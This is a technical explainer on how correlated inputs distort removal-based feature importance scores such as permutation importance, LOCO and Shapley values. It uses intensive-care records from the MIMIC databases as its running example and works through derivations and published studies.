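# How Correlated Features Distort Removal-Based Importance Scores, with Intensive-Care Time Series as the Test Case

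## Removal scores and intensive-care records

Feature importance scores rank a predictive model's inputs, or features, by how much each one affects the model's predictions. A hospital model, for example, might use a patient's age, heart rate and blood test results to predict the probability that the patient dies before discharge. Analysts use these scores because the models, mostly neural networks and large collections of decision trees, have too many parameters for anyone to see directly how they make predictions.

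Many importance scores are computed by removing a feature, whether by blanking it out, overwriting it or shuffling it, and measuring how much the model's output or error changes. Each score is called a removal-based importance, and a set of them, one per input, is an attribution. These scores can mislead when features overlap. Removing a patient's systolic blood pressure but keeping the mean pressure takes little information from the model, so its output may change only slightly even if blood pressure is important. Intensive-care records contain many such overlaps, and researchers use these records to compare explanation methods, which makes them a natural test case.

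### Three choices behind every score

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 published explanation methods in terms of three choices: what replaces a removed value, which output the analyst measures, and how the analyst combines the effects of removing different sets of features. Each choice can be made independently of the others, so two methods with unrelated names may differ in only one of them.

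A stand-in is necessary because a network built to take 164 numbers cannot run on 163. The replacement rule settles what goes into the empty place. The crudest rule is a constant, such as zero or the feature's median. A more careful one borrows values from other patients and averages the model's output over them:

$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $S$ is the set of features that remain, $x_S$ their values for the patient at hand, and $X_{\bar S}$ the removed features, with values drawn from the whole population. Both rules are forms of marginal replacement: they take no account of what the remaining features reveal about this patient. Conditional replacement does take account of it:

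$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

An analyst might remove the systolic pressure of a patient in shock whose mean arterial pressure is 55 mmHg. Marginal replacement may substitute a systolic pressure of 140 mmHg from a patient with hypertension. Conditional replacement draws only on patients with similar values for the remaining features, including a mean pressure near 55, so the substitute will probably be between 70 and 90. The analyst can also train a new model without systolic pressure, which requires no substitute value.

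A removal score can measure the change in the model's prediction or in its loss, a number for how wrong the prediction was, which requires knowing the true outcome. Suppose that removing a potassium reading lowers a patient's predicted risk of death from 40% to 30%. The reading's effect on the prediction is ten percentage points whether or not the patient died. Its score based on loss is positive if the patient died and negative if the patient survived, because the prediction for a surviving patient would have been better without the reading.

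An analyst can also average the loss over a whole dataset, so that the score describes the model in general instead of one prediction. A hospital deciding whether to keep buying a test needs this average score, but a doctor who wants to know why the alarm went off for a particular patient needs the score for that prediction. The two scores can disagree without either being wrong, since an input may determine the prediction in a few cases but barely affect the average.

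The simplest approach removes one feature at a time, putting each back before removing the next, and does not combine the effects. It takes only one removal per feature, but it misses joint effects. Covert and colleagues warn that it can give near-zero scores to every feature in a correlated group, even when the group as a whole matters a good deal.

### The common scores

Permutation importance goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman, who introduced it in 2001 for random forests. The analyst trains the model once, shuffles one feature's values across cases, and measures how much the error rises. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, a paper on a software package for such scores, define it as the average extra loss per case:

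$$I^{\text{perm}}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[\,L(Y, f(X'_j, X_{-j})) - L(Y, f(X))\,\big]$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $Y$ the true outcome, $X'_j$ the shuffled feature and $X_{-j}$ all the other features, left unchanged. Shuffling is random, so the analyst should repeat it and average the results.

Leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO, drops the feature and trains the model again:

$$I^{\text{LOCO}}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[\,L(Y, f_{-j}(X_{-j})) - L(Y, f(X))\,\big]$$

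Permutation importance runs scrambled data through the same model $f$, while LOCO uses a second model, $f_{-j}$, which could learn during training to compensate for the missing feature using the others. LOCO also requires one extra round of training per feature.

Masking a single input, called occlusion in image research, means setting it to zero or another constant and recording the change in one prediction. In a patient's record, the input is often a single cell (one variable at one time step, such as heart rate in hour 12).

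Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. A feature's Shapley value is the average effect of adding it to every possible set of the other features:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \left[u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of all $d$ features and $u(S)$ is the measured output when only the features in $S$ are present. The weights give the same result as averaging over sets of the same size and then averaging those results over the sizes.

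An invented example shows how much the combination rule matters. A model with two inputs, lactate and age, gives one patient a 10% risk of death with neither input, 22% with lactate alone, 16% with age alone, and 34% with both. Removing each input singly from the full model gives 34 − 16 = 18 points for lactate and 34 − 22 = 12 for age. Adding each singly to the empty model gives 12 for lactate and 6 for age. The Shapley values are the averages, 15 for lactate and 9 for age. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the full and empty models' predictions, which here is 34 − 10 = 24 points. The single removals add up to 30 because part of the effect arises only when both inputs are present, and each removal counts that part in full.

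Computing Shapley values exactly requires considering every set of features. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ sets, a 50-digit number for 164 features, so in practice software samples the sets or the orders in which to add features. SHAP, a widely used method, computes Shapley values for single predictions, and SAGE computes them for whole models.

| Score | Replacement | Measured output | Combination |
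|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | marginal (shuffled values) | average loss | remove one feature |
| LOCO | none; new model | average loss | remove one feature |
| Masking of one input | zero or other constant | one prediction | remove one input |
| SHAP | marginal or conditional | one prediction | Shapley value |
| SAGE | marginal or conditional | average loss | Shapley value |

### Correlation and dependence

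The correlation of two variables, in the usual sense of Pearson's coefficient, is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations:

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X_1, X_2)}{\sigma_1 \sigma_2}$$

Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points of a scatter plot follow a straight line. Dependence is broader. Two variables are dependent if learning the value of one changes the probabilities for the other, and independent otherwise. For example, if very cold and very feverish patients both die more often than the rest, body temperature helps predict death even when its correlation with death is close to zero.

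Looking at variables two at a time can also miss dependence. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two fair coin tosses and an outcome that equals 1 when exactly one of them comes up heads. Any two of the three variables are independent, yet the tosses together determine the outcome.

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) notes that marginal and conditional replacement give the same Shapley values when features are uncorrelated. Strictly, this is guaranteed only when the features are independent, because conditional replacement uses any information the remaining features carry about the missing one, whether or not the relation is linear.

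### What the model uses, and what the data contain

When the two rules disagree, the choice between them depends on whether the score is meant to measure which inputs this particular model uses or which inputs carry information about the outcome, regardless of how any model uses them.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares marginal and conditional replacement using a linear model of five-year mortality, fitted to US health survey data on 25,535 people. The model used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but had no access to body mass index. Body mass index received a Shapley value of zero under marginal replacement but a nonzero value under conditional replacement, because it correlates with features the model does use. The conditional result is wrong as a description of the model's arithmetic, but reasonable as a description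 of what body mass index reveals about the prediction. It could also alert an auditor to a model that uses correlated features as a stand-in for an excluded attribute, such as ethnicity.

The same group then tested each rule on a task suited to it. For a loan model, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set the top ones to the population mean one at a time. The predicted odds of default fell much faster under the marginal ranking. This is unsurprising because, for a linear model, the marginal Shapley value is the coefficient times the feature's distance from the mean, which is exactly the change that the test measures. The second task used gene activity in leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise, and the conditional ranking was better at recovering the 40. Together, the results support Chen and colleagues' view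 that neither rule is right in general.

Asking what information a feature carries can mean several things. Ewald and colleagues describe a doctor with a panel of biomarkers who may want to know whether a marker is associated with the disease at all, whether it adds anything once all the other markers are known, or whether a smaller set could replace the full panel. A marker that is a noisy copy of another may be associated with the disease but add nothing once the other is known. In the coin example, each toss is unrelated to the outcome on its own but adds information once the rest is known. No single score is enough to answer more than one of these questions, and a high score is sometimes not enough to answer even one. For example, Ewald and colleagues construct a model for which shuffling a feature raises the squared error from 1 to 3, although the feature is independent of the outcome.

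Such disagreements also occur in ordinary data. When Ewald and colleagues fitted a random forest to 731 days of bicycle rentals, permutation importance and LOCO ranked the top features differently, although the model explained 90% of the variance on test data.

Burk and colleagues separate a feature's importance for one fitted model from its importance for a learning procedure, which may produce a somewhat different model from each new sample of patients. They separate both from its importance in the process that generated the data. Permutation importance on a single trained network measures importance for that network. To estimate importance for the procedure, the analyst usually has to train repeatedly.

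### The MIMIC records

MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) is a series of freely accessible databases of de-identified records from one hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes 53,423 adult intensive-care stays by 38,597 patients between 2001 and 2012, with an in-hospital mortality of 11.5%. Nurses verified vital signs roughly every hour, and an average admission has 380 laboratory measurements. The successor, MIMIC-IV, covers 2008 to 2019. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) reports 73,181 intensive-care stays in version 2.2, with a mortality of 11.6%. *M3*, a paper on querying the database through a language model, reports 94,458 stays as of version 3.0. Because the two databases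 share a hospital and several years, replicating a finding in both is a weaker test than replicating it in two different hospitals.

Raw records are lists of events at irregular times, but many models need a regular table. Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022) show the usual conversion in *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*. They took the first 24 hours of each patient's first intensive-care stay and averaged all readings of a variable within the same hour. They filled each gap with the patient's previous value or, if there was none, a later one. If the patient had no value for a variable, they used the training average. This gave 43,005 stays, each a grid of 24 hours by 164 features, or 3,936 cells. If the hospital ran a laboratory test only once in those 24 hours, all 24 cells for that test contain the same number.

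Models that cannot take sequences received the minimum, maximum and mean of each of the 122 time-varying features, plus a urine total and 42 fixed features such as age and existing illnesses, for a total of 409 columns. The three summaries of each feature overlap by construction, because the mean cannot lie outside the minimum and maximum.

The task in that study was to predict in-hospital mortality from the first day of data. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) added readmission within 30 days and a stay of more than seven days as prediction targets. It used 48-hour episodes with 135 variables from MIMIC-III or 132 from MIMIC-IV.

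### Inputs that overlap

Many variables in such a grid are near-duplicates, because a formula links them or because they reflect the function of the same organ. The relations below are standard clinical ones.

| Inputs | What links them | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Systolic, diastolic and mean blood pressure | mean ≈ diastolic + ⅓ × (systolic − diastolic) | 120 and 80 mmHg give a mean of about 93 |
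| Haemoglobin and haematocrit | both reflect the quantity of red cells; haematocrit in % ≈ 3 × haemoglobin in g/dL | 10 g/dL goes with about 30% |
| Bicarbonate, total CO2, base excess and pH | bicarbonate follows from pH and CO2 pressure; total CO2 is bicarbonate plus a little dissolved gas; base excess is a formula in pH and bicarbonate | at pH 7.40 and a CO2 pressure of 40 mmHg, bicarbonate is about 24 mmol/L, total CO2 about 25 and base excess about 0 |
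| Urea and creatinine | the kidneys clear both from the blood | both rise in kidney failure; bleeding in the gut raises mainly urea |
| Prothrombin time (PT) and international normalised ratio (INR), measures of clotting | INR = (PT ÷ normal PT), raised to a power that depends on the reagent | 18 s against a normal 12 s gives 1.5 when the power is 1 |

The strength of the link varies from row to row. PT and INR are almost the same measurement on two scales, as long as the laboratory uses the same reagent. Urea and creatinine can diverge, which is why doctors look at the ratio between them. Record-keeping also creates duplicates. Johnson and colleagues report that the Boston hospital's central system automatically sends laboratory results to the bedside system, so some values exist in both.

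Correlations between pairs of features can understate the overlap within a group. Suppose systolic pressure has a standard deviation of 20 mmHg and diastolic pressure has a standard deviation of 12 mmHg, their correlation is 0.6, and the formula for mean pressure holds exactly. Mean pressure then has a correlation of 0.87 with systolic pressure and 0.91 with diastolic pressure. An analyst who screened for pairs with correlations above 0.95 would flag none of the three features, although any two of them determine the third.

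## Two inputs that carry the same information

The three blood pressures are an extreme case of overlap. Partial overlap is more common, and a model with two inputs is enough to work out its effect on each score. Suppose that an outcome is the sum of two inputs and some noise:

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + \varepsilon$$

The two inputs are jointly normal with correlation $r$, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$ and is independent of both. Suppose training has found the true weights, so the model predicts $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$. The only remaining error is the noise, so the mean squared error is $\sigma^2$. The two inputs play identical roles, so $X_1$ and $X_2$ receive the same score.

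### Deriving the scores

Permutation importance replaces $X_1$ with $X'_1$, a value from another case. The prediction becomes $X'_1 + X_2$, and the error becomes

$$Y - (X'_1 + X_2) = X_1 - X'_1 + \varepsilon$$

The three terms on the right are independent, so their variances sum to $1 + 1 + \sigma^2$. Subtracting the original error of $\sigma^2$ leaves a rise of 2. This rise doesn't depend on the correlation, because the shuffled value comes from the overall distribution of $X_1$ and the model still gives it a weight of 1. Half of the rise comes from losing the true value and half from adding a wrong one. Setting $X_1$ to its mean of 0 adds no wrong value, so it raises the error by only 1.

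Conditional replacement draws $X'_1$ from cases with the same value of $X_2$. When $X_2 = x_2$, $X_1$ has mean $r x_2$ and variance $1 - r^2$. The true value and the substitute share that mean, so their difference has mean zero and variance $2(1 - r^2)$, which equals the rise in error.

LOCO trains a new model on $X_2$ alone. The best guess at $X_1$ is $rX_2$, so the best prediction of $Y$ is $X_2 + rX_2 = (1 + r)X_2$. At $r = 0.95$, the weight on $X_2$ rises from 1 to 1.95 because $X_2$ also helps predict the missing input. The new model's error is $X_1 - rX_2 + \varepsilon$, with variance $1 - r^2 + \sigma^2$, so removing $X_1$ raises the error variance by $1 - r^2$.

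LOCO gives half the score of conditional replacement because the retrained model uses the average value of $X_1$ given $X_2$, while conditional replacement uses a random draw, which adds its own variation. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, prove that this holds for any true regression function $\mu$, linear or not. Under squared error, LOCO and half the rise from conditional replacement both equal

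$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\mu(X) \mid X_{-j})\big]$$

which is the variation in the prediction that remains once all the other inputs are known. The proof assumes a model that has learned $\mu$ exactly. The two scores may also differ under other losses, and models of mortality usually minimise one of those.

If the analyst drops both inputs and retrains, the best prediction is the mean of $Y$, which is 0. The error is then $X_1 + X_2 + \varepsilon$, and the mean squared error rises by $1 + 1 + 2r = 2 + 2r$.

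| Correlation $r$ | Permutation of $X_1$ | Conditional replacement of $X_1$ | LOCO for $X_1$ | Dropping both and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.87 | 2 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 3.74 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 0.195 | 0.0975 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

At $r = 0.95$, an input's permutation score is about 20 times its LOCO score on the same data. The LOCO scores of the two inputs add up to 0.195, which is 5% of what the inputs contribute together. If the inputs were independent, their LOCO scores would add up to their full joint contribution.

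The same pattern holds for other weights and for more inputs. In a linear model, as Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, show, LOCO is the squared weight multiplied by the variance of the input that the other inputs cannot predict:

$$I^{\text{LOCO}}_j = \beta_j^2 \; \mathbb{E}\big[(X_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j \mid X_{-j}])^2\big]$$

Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, derive both scores for any number of equally correlated inputs. They take the square root of each rise in error, so the permutation score is $\beta_j\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j)}$ and the LOCO score is $\beta_j(1-\Delta)\sqrt{1+c}$. Here $\Delta$ runs from 0 for independent inputs to 1 for identical ones, and $c$ is the fraction of the removed input's weight that each remaining input absorbs. They inferred the formula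 for $c$ from simulations and did not prove it, but for two inputs it reduces to $r$, which matches the weight of $1 + r$ derived above.

The LOCO score is proportional to the t-statistic of ordinary regression, the estimated coefficient divided by its standard error, while the permutation score follows the coefficient itself. The same disagreement appears in regression tables where two correlated predictors both have large coefficients but neither is statistically significant.

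### Replaceable, not irrelevant

Let $X_1$ be systolic pressure and $X_2$ mean pressure, each rescaled to a variance of 1, with the correlation of 0.87 calculated earlier. An invented severity score is their sum plus noise. If a hospital stopped recording systolic pressure and retrained the model, the new model would put a weight of 1.87 on mean pressure, and the error would rise by 0.24. Dropping mean pressure instead would raise the error by the same amount. Dropping both would raise it by 3.74, because no remaining input would indicate that a patient was in shock.

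Each LOCO score correctly measures what the model loses when one input is removed and the other stays. But a doctor who saw only the two scores might conclude that blood pressure hardly matters. Verdinelli and Wasserman warn against this misreading and call the effect correlation distortion. Bladen and colleagues distinguish sensitivity from necessity. The model is sensitive to the input because changing it would alter the predictions a good deal, but the input isn't necessary because a retrained model could do without it.

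If the model also receives diastolic pressure, and the formula linking the three pressures holds exactly, all three LOCO scores are zero whatever the weights, even though no two of the pressures have a correlation above 0.91. The hospital can drop any one of them without making the predictions worse. Once it does, the other two are no longer redundant in the same way, so their scores must be recalculated.

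Other inputs can make up for a missing one only if they are available and someone retrains the model without it. If the systolic readings stop arriving one night and the software fills the gap with their average, the error in the example rises by 1, which is four times the LOCO score. A second hospital that does not record mean pressure still needs systolic pressure.

Redundancy can also occur without any correlation. Du and colleagues consider two inputs, one of which is the square of the other. For example, a patient table might have one column for temperature, recorded as the difference from the average, and another for the square of that difference. If temperatures are spread symmetrically around the average, the correlation between the columns is zero. Suppose risk depends only on the squared column. Its LOCO score is still zero, because a model retrained without it can compute the square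 from the temperature. The temperature column also scores zero, because the squared column already contains everything relevant. A check for correlated pairs would not detect this redundancy.

Scores near zero are also hard to estimate. The sampling distribution of the LOCO estimate changes shape as the true score approaches zero, so the usual confidence intervals fail there. Verdinelli and Wasserman know of no interval that is both valid and narrow near zero. The available fixes widen the interval, which makes it harder to distinguish an input with a small unique contribution from one with none.

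### Other types of model

Trained models only approximate the true weights, and many are not linear. Altmann's *PFI, LOCO and Correlated Features* compared permutation importance and LOCO for a linear model, a random forest and a support vector machine, which predicts from a case's similarity to selected training cases. The simulated data had 1,000 cases and an outcome equal to the sum of four inputs plus a little noise. Altmann set the correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.99, kept the other two inputs independent, and added a fifth input unrelated to the outcome. Each score was the error after removal divided by the error before, so a score of 1 means removal had no effect. Altmann averaged the scores over ten splits into training and test data.

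As the formula predicts, the LOCO scores of $X_1$ and $X_2$ fell in all three models as the correlation rose. In the random forest, they were close to 1 at a correlation of 0.99. In the support vector machine, they fell so low that the useless fifth input moved up in the ranking.

Permutation importance depended on the model. The linear model gave all four real inputs nearly the same score at every correlation, again as predicted. The random forest ranked $X_1$ and $X_2$ above the two independent inputs once the correlation passed 0.5, with average ranks of about 1.5 and 3.5, although all four had equal weights. The support vector machine showed the same effect, but weaker. When Altmann raised the weight of $X_4$ to 1.2, the forest still ranked $X_1$ and $X_2$ above it at high correlations, while the other two models ranked $X_4$ first.

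An analyst using the forest could therefore rank the same two inputs at the top with one method and near the bottom with the other. Altmann attributes the inputs' high permutation scores to shuffled combinations that lie far from the training data, and Bladen and colleagues attribute them to how trees choose where to split.

High correlation can also lower permutation scores. Altmann also trained a random forest on Boston house prices and then added an exact copy of its most important feature, the percentage of residents of lower social status. The permutation score fell from about 4.3 to about 2.4 for each copy, because the forest divided its splits between them, and the number of rooms now ranked first. LOCO rated both copies as unimportant. The constant score of 2 in the derivation therefore depends on the model's weights staying fixed.

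### Leave-one-out scores after cardiac arrest

Clinical researchers use these scores to identify the most important predictors. In *Identifying important clinical features for post-cardiac arrest neurological prognostication using clinical BERT*, Kasturi, Proctor and colleagues (2026) studied 12 variables for predicting how well the brain recovers after cardiac arrest. They used a classifier built on ClinicalBERT, a language model trained on clinical notes, and measured how much its performance fell when they left out each variable. Neuron-specific enolase at 48 hours, a blood marker of damage to nerve cells, had the highest score, followed by the initial heart rhythm and then the time until the heart started beating again. Age and gender contributed little.

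In their abstract, Kasturi and colleagues do not mention correlation between the variables or whether they retrained the classifier after each removal. The enolase level probably carries some of the same information as the time to recovery, because the longer the brain goes without blood, the more nerve cells die and release enolase. If the classifier was retrained, each score reflects only the information that the other 11 variables could not supply. Age may have scored low because it is uninformative or because other variables already reflect it, and we cannot tell which from the score.

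Kasturi and colleagues also report that the top three variables account for about 75% of the total predictive capacity. Leave-one-out scores do not necessarily add up to a model's total performance, and in the two-input example they add up to only 5% of it. It is therefore safer to read the 75% as a share of the summed scores. A simple check would be to remove enolase and the time to recovery together and compare the loss in performance with the sum of their separate scores.

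### Removing inputs as a group

Group removal measures how much the model depends on a set of inputs as a whole. Dropping both inputs and retraining gives a score of 3.9 at $r = 0.95$, which shows that the low individual scores are due to redundancy. An analyst can also permute the group without retraining, by moving both inputs' values together from one patient to another. This raises the error by twice the variance of $X_1 + X_2$, or 7.8. Altmann recommends group permutation because it keeps the pairs realistic, with each patient receiving both the systolic and mean pressure of one other patient. The pair may still clash with inputs outside the group, such as the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure.

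In intensive care, clinical knowledge is often enough to decide which inputs belong together, as with the three pressures or PT and INR. Analysts can also group inputs by their correlations in the data. *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, a tutorial for the Python library scikit-learn, starts from Spearman correlations. These compare the rank order of values, so they also detect curved relations, as long as the relations keep rising or keep falling. An algorithm then merges the most similar features step by step into a tree, and the analyst picks the height at which to cut the tree into clusters.

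The tutorial's data come from breast cancer patients. A random forest reached 97% accuracy on test data, yet shuffling any single feature lowered its accuracy on the training data by at most 1.2 percentage points. The developers then kept one feature from each cluster and retrained. Accuracy stayed at 97%, so the discarded features had added very little.

Keeping one feature per cluster is riskier when the outcome depends on the difference between correlated inputs. The ratio of urea to creatinine is one such case, because on a logarithmic scale a ratio becomes a difference. Suppose that

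$$Y = X_1 - X_2 + \varepsilon$$

where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the logarithms of urea and creatinine, rescaled to a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.95. The variance of the difference is $2 - 2r = 0.1$, and this is all there is to predict. A clustering algorithm would put the two in one cluster and might keep only urea, which on its own explains $(1 - r)^2 = 0.0025$ of the 0.1. Almost everything would be lost.

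Each input's LOCO score here is 0.0975, the same as when the outcome was the sum of the two inputs. For the sum, that score was 2.5% of the group's score of 3.9, and either input could replace the other. Here it is 97.5% of the group's score of 0.1, and neither input can replace the other. A small LOCO score is therefore evidence of redundancy only if the group's score is much larger.

Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest a way to make this comparison without fixing the groups in advance. The analyst computes the LOCO score of the input of interest, adds the input most correlated with it, computes the score of the pair, and continues until the group contains every input. A plot shows how the score grows with the group. In the example with the sum, it jumps from 0.0975 to 3.9 when the analyst adds the second input. Some growth is normal because an added input may matter in its own right. With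 independent inputs, the score would rise from 1 to 2. A jump suggests redundancy when it far exceeds the added input's own score.

Grouping removes detail. A reader cannot tell from a score of 3.9 for blood pressure whether the model relies on the systolic reading, the mean or both. Comparisons also favor larger groups, because adding members to a group can never lower its ideal LOCO score. A group of five blood-gas values may outrank lactate partly because it has more members.

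A related shortcut is to compute LOCO after leaving out the inputs that overlap with the one of interest. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, tried this by excluding every input whose correlation with the chosen one was above 0.5. In the two-input example, this rule would exclude $X_2$ and give $X_1$ a score of $(1 + r)^2 = 3.80$. This score measures how useful $X_1$ is when its near-duplicates are unavailable, and it credits $X_1$ with most of what $X_2$ contributes. The shortcut worked as an estimate of an input's contribution free of correlation in some of their simulations and failed completely in others.

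### Averaging over retrained models

Shapley values share out the joint contribution, so that nothing disappears when inputs overlap. With two inputs, the calculation averages over the two orders in which they can enter the model. If $X_1$ enters first, a model trained on it alone explains $(1 + r)^2 = 3.8025$ of the variance in $Y$. If it enters second, it adds only its LOCO score of 0.0975. The average is

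$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1+r)^2 + (1-r^2)\right] = 1 + r = 1.95$$

The two values add up to 3.9, the full effect of dropping both inputs. With more inputs, the Shapley value is still an average of LOCO scores, taken over models trained on every smaller set of inputs.

The result is an input's share of all the available predictive information, with the overlapping part divided among the inputs that carry it. This quantity is sensible when nobody knows which inputs a model will have. Intensive-care patients do not all receive the same tests, so a model may well have to predict from systolic pressure without the mean, or the reverse. Verdinelli and Wasserman object that most of the smaller models predict badly and would never be used, so how well they perform should not affect an input's importance in the full model. The objection is strong for a table of 164 features, because almost none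 of the possible subsets occur in practice.

Shapley averaging also gives credit to inputs that the outcome does not depend on directly, as conditional replacement did for body mass index in the mortality model. Suppose $Y = 2X_1 + \varepsilon$, so $X_2$ has a weight of zero, and keep the correlation at 0.95. Alone, $X_1$ explains 4 units of variance and $X_2$ explains $(2 \times 0.95)^2 = 3.61$; together they explain 4. The Shapley values are 2.195 for $X_1$ and 1.805 for $X_2$, so $X_2$ receives 45% of the credit because it is strongly correlated with $X_1$.

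Shapley averaging also divides credit among duplicates. If one input explains a variance of $\beta^2$ and the table contains $d$ perfect copies of it, each copy receives $\beta^2/d$. If a clinical variable enters the table as a minimum, a maximum and a mean, its credit may be split three ways, while the credit for a variable with a single column stays whole. Shapley averaging therefore does not correct for correlation in general, although Verdinelli and Wasserman cite several papers that say it does.

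Verdinelli and Wasserman note that accurate estimates require a number of sampled models proportional to the number of cases, which can mean retraining thousands of times. Du and colleagues propose disentangled feature importance, which requires less computation. It transforms the inputs into independent variables, scores those variables, and assigns the scores back to the original inputs according to how strongly each input varies with each variable. When the inputs are normal and the outcome is linear, the method reproduces a classical way of dividing explained variance, which here also gives 1.95 to each input. The scores depend on the analyst's choice of transformation, and Du and colleagues warn that a high score does not show that an input is indispensable.

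### Decorrelated LOCO

Verdinelli and Wasserman's decorrelated LOCO measures what the LOCO score would have been if the input had been independent of the others, with the outcome depending on the inputs in the same way as before. For two inputs, the definition is

$$\psi_0 = \iint \big(\mu(x_1, x_2) - \mu_0(x_2)\big)^2\, p(x_1)\, p(x_2)\, dx_1\, dx_2$$

Here $\mu(x_1, x_2)$ is the best prediction from both inputs, and $\mu_0(x_2)$ is its average over all values of $X_1$, including values unlikely to occur with $x_2$. The product $p(x_1)\,p(x_2)$ treats the inputs as independent. In the example, $\mu$ is $x_1 + x_2$ and $\mu_0$ is $x_2$. Their difference is $x_1$, which has variance 1, so the score is 1 at any correlation. Verdinelli and Wasserman later divided the score by the input's variance, so that in any linear model it equals the input's squared weight.

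For blood pressure, this score measures how much worse predictions would be without the systolic reading in an imaginary population where mean pressure carries no information about systolic pressure. It describes how the outcome depends on systolic pressure, which may interest a researcher. It is of little use to a hospital that wants to take fewer measurements, because the real overlap between the two pressures is what would let the hospital skip one.

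Estimating the score requires predictions for combinations of values that the data do not contain, such as a systolic pressure of 80 mmHg with a mean of 110. This can make the confidence intervals unreliable. In the 2021 paper's simulations, which paired four examples with three kinds of regression, the intervals for decorrelated LOCO contained the true value in 0% to 88% of runs, depending on the pairing. Verdinelli and Wasserman got better results by assuming a simpler model, in which the input has a linear effect whose size can vary with the other inputs. The intervals then contained the true value in at least 85% of runs for ten of the twelve pairings, but in only 30% and 0% for the other two.

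When two inputs are perfectly correlated, no data can show how the outcome would respond to one without the other. The confidence interval for decorrelated LOCO is then infinitely wide, which Verdinelli and Wasserman consider the right answer because the separate importance of each input is unknown. In the same situation, LOCO gives a score of zero and Shapley averaging gives each input an equal share, and neither score indicates that the data cannot determine their separate importance.

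Their case for decorrelation rests on the axiom that an input's importance should not depend on how it is related to the other inputs. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) argues that whether this axiom is needed depends on what the analyst wants importance to capture. The axiom should not apply to the hospital's purchasing decision, for example.

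By 2023, Verdinelli and Wasserman themselves called the correction for correlation a Faustian bargain, because it exchanges one bias for another. They recommend a normalised LOCO, which divides the ordinary score by the part of the input's variance that the other inputs cannot predict. In the example, this gives $0.0975 / 0.0975 = 1$, which is again the squared weight, and the calculation needs no impossible combinations of input values. Some distortion usually remains in nonlinear models.

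Dividing by a small number also magnifies errors. If the estimated LOCO score were too high by 0.05, the normalised score would be 1.5 instead of 1. In a simulation with 21 correlated inputs, Verdinelli and Wasserman found that standard random forests underestimated the normalised score, and more so as the correlation rose. They corrected this by fitting a linear regression first and training the forest on the residuals. Such a correction cannot help with the three blood pressures, where the LOCO score and the unpredictable variance are both zero, so the normalised score is undefined.

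## How training divides credit among correlated inputs

The derivation for two inputs assumed that training had found the true weights. When inputs are correlated, many other combinations of weights predict almost as well, so any score computed from the trained model depends on which combination training happened to reach.

### Equally accurate models, different scores

In the two-input example at $r = 0.95$, let the model have the weights $1 + t$ and $1 - t$ instead of 1 and 1. Its squared error exceeds the minimum by

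$$t^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_1 - X_2) = 2(1 - r)\,t^2 = 0.1\,t^2$$

The excess is small because the two inputs nearly always rise and fall together, so moving weight from one to the other barely changes the predictions. The permutation scores change much more:

$$I_1 = 2(1 + t)(1 + rt), \qquad I_2 = 2(1 - t)(1 - rt)$$

| Weights | Extra squared error | Permutation of $X_1$ | Permutation of $X_2$ | Both shuffled together |
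|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 7.8 |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.025 | 4.4 | 0.5 | 7.8 |
| 2 and 0 | 0.1 | 7.8 | 0 | 7.8 |

The extra error in the last row is less than 3% of the 3.9 units of variance that the inputs explain, but $X_2$ has gone from equal importance to none. SHAP values with marginal replacement shift in the same way. For a patient with both inputs one standard deviation above the mean, all three models predict 2, but the inputs receive credits of 1 and 1 in the first model and 2 and 0 in the last.

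Each score is correct for its own model but misleads an analyst who takes it as a fact about patients. Shuffling the pair together avoids this problem because the group score is 7.8 for every split. LOCO also changes little across splits, from slightly below zero to 0.0975, because it retrains the model.

### What decides the split

The division of credit depends partly on chance in the training sample. With 100 patients and a noise variance of 1, the standard error of $t$ in an ordinary regression is about 0.32, compared with 0.07 if the inputs were independent. A deviation of one standard error can turn scores of 2 and 2 into 3.4 and 1.0.

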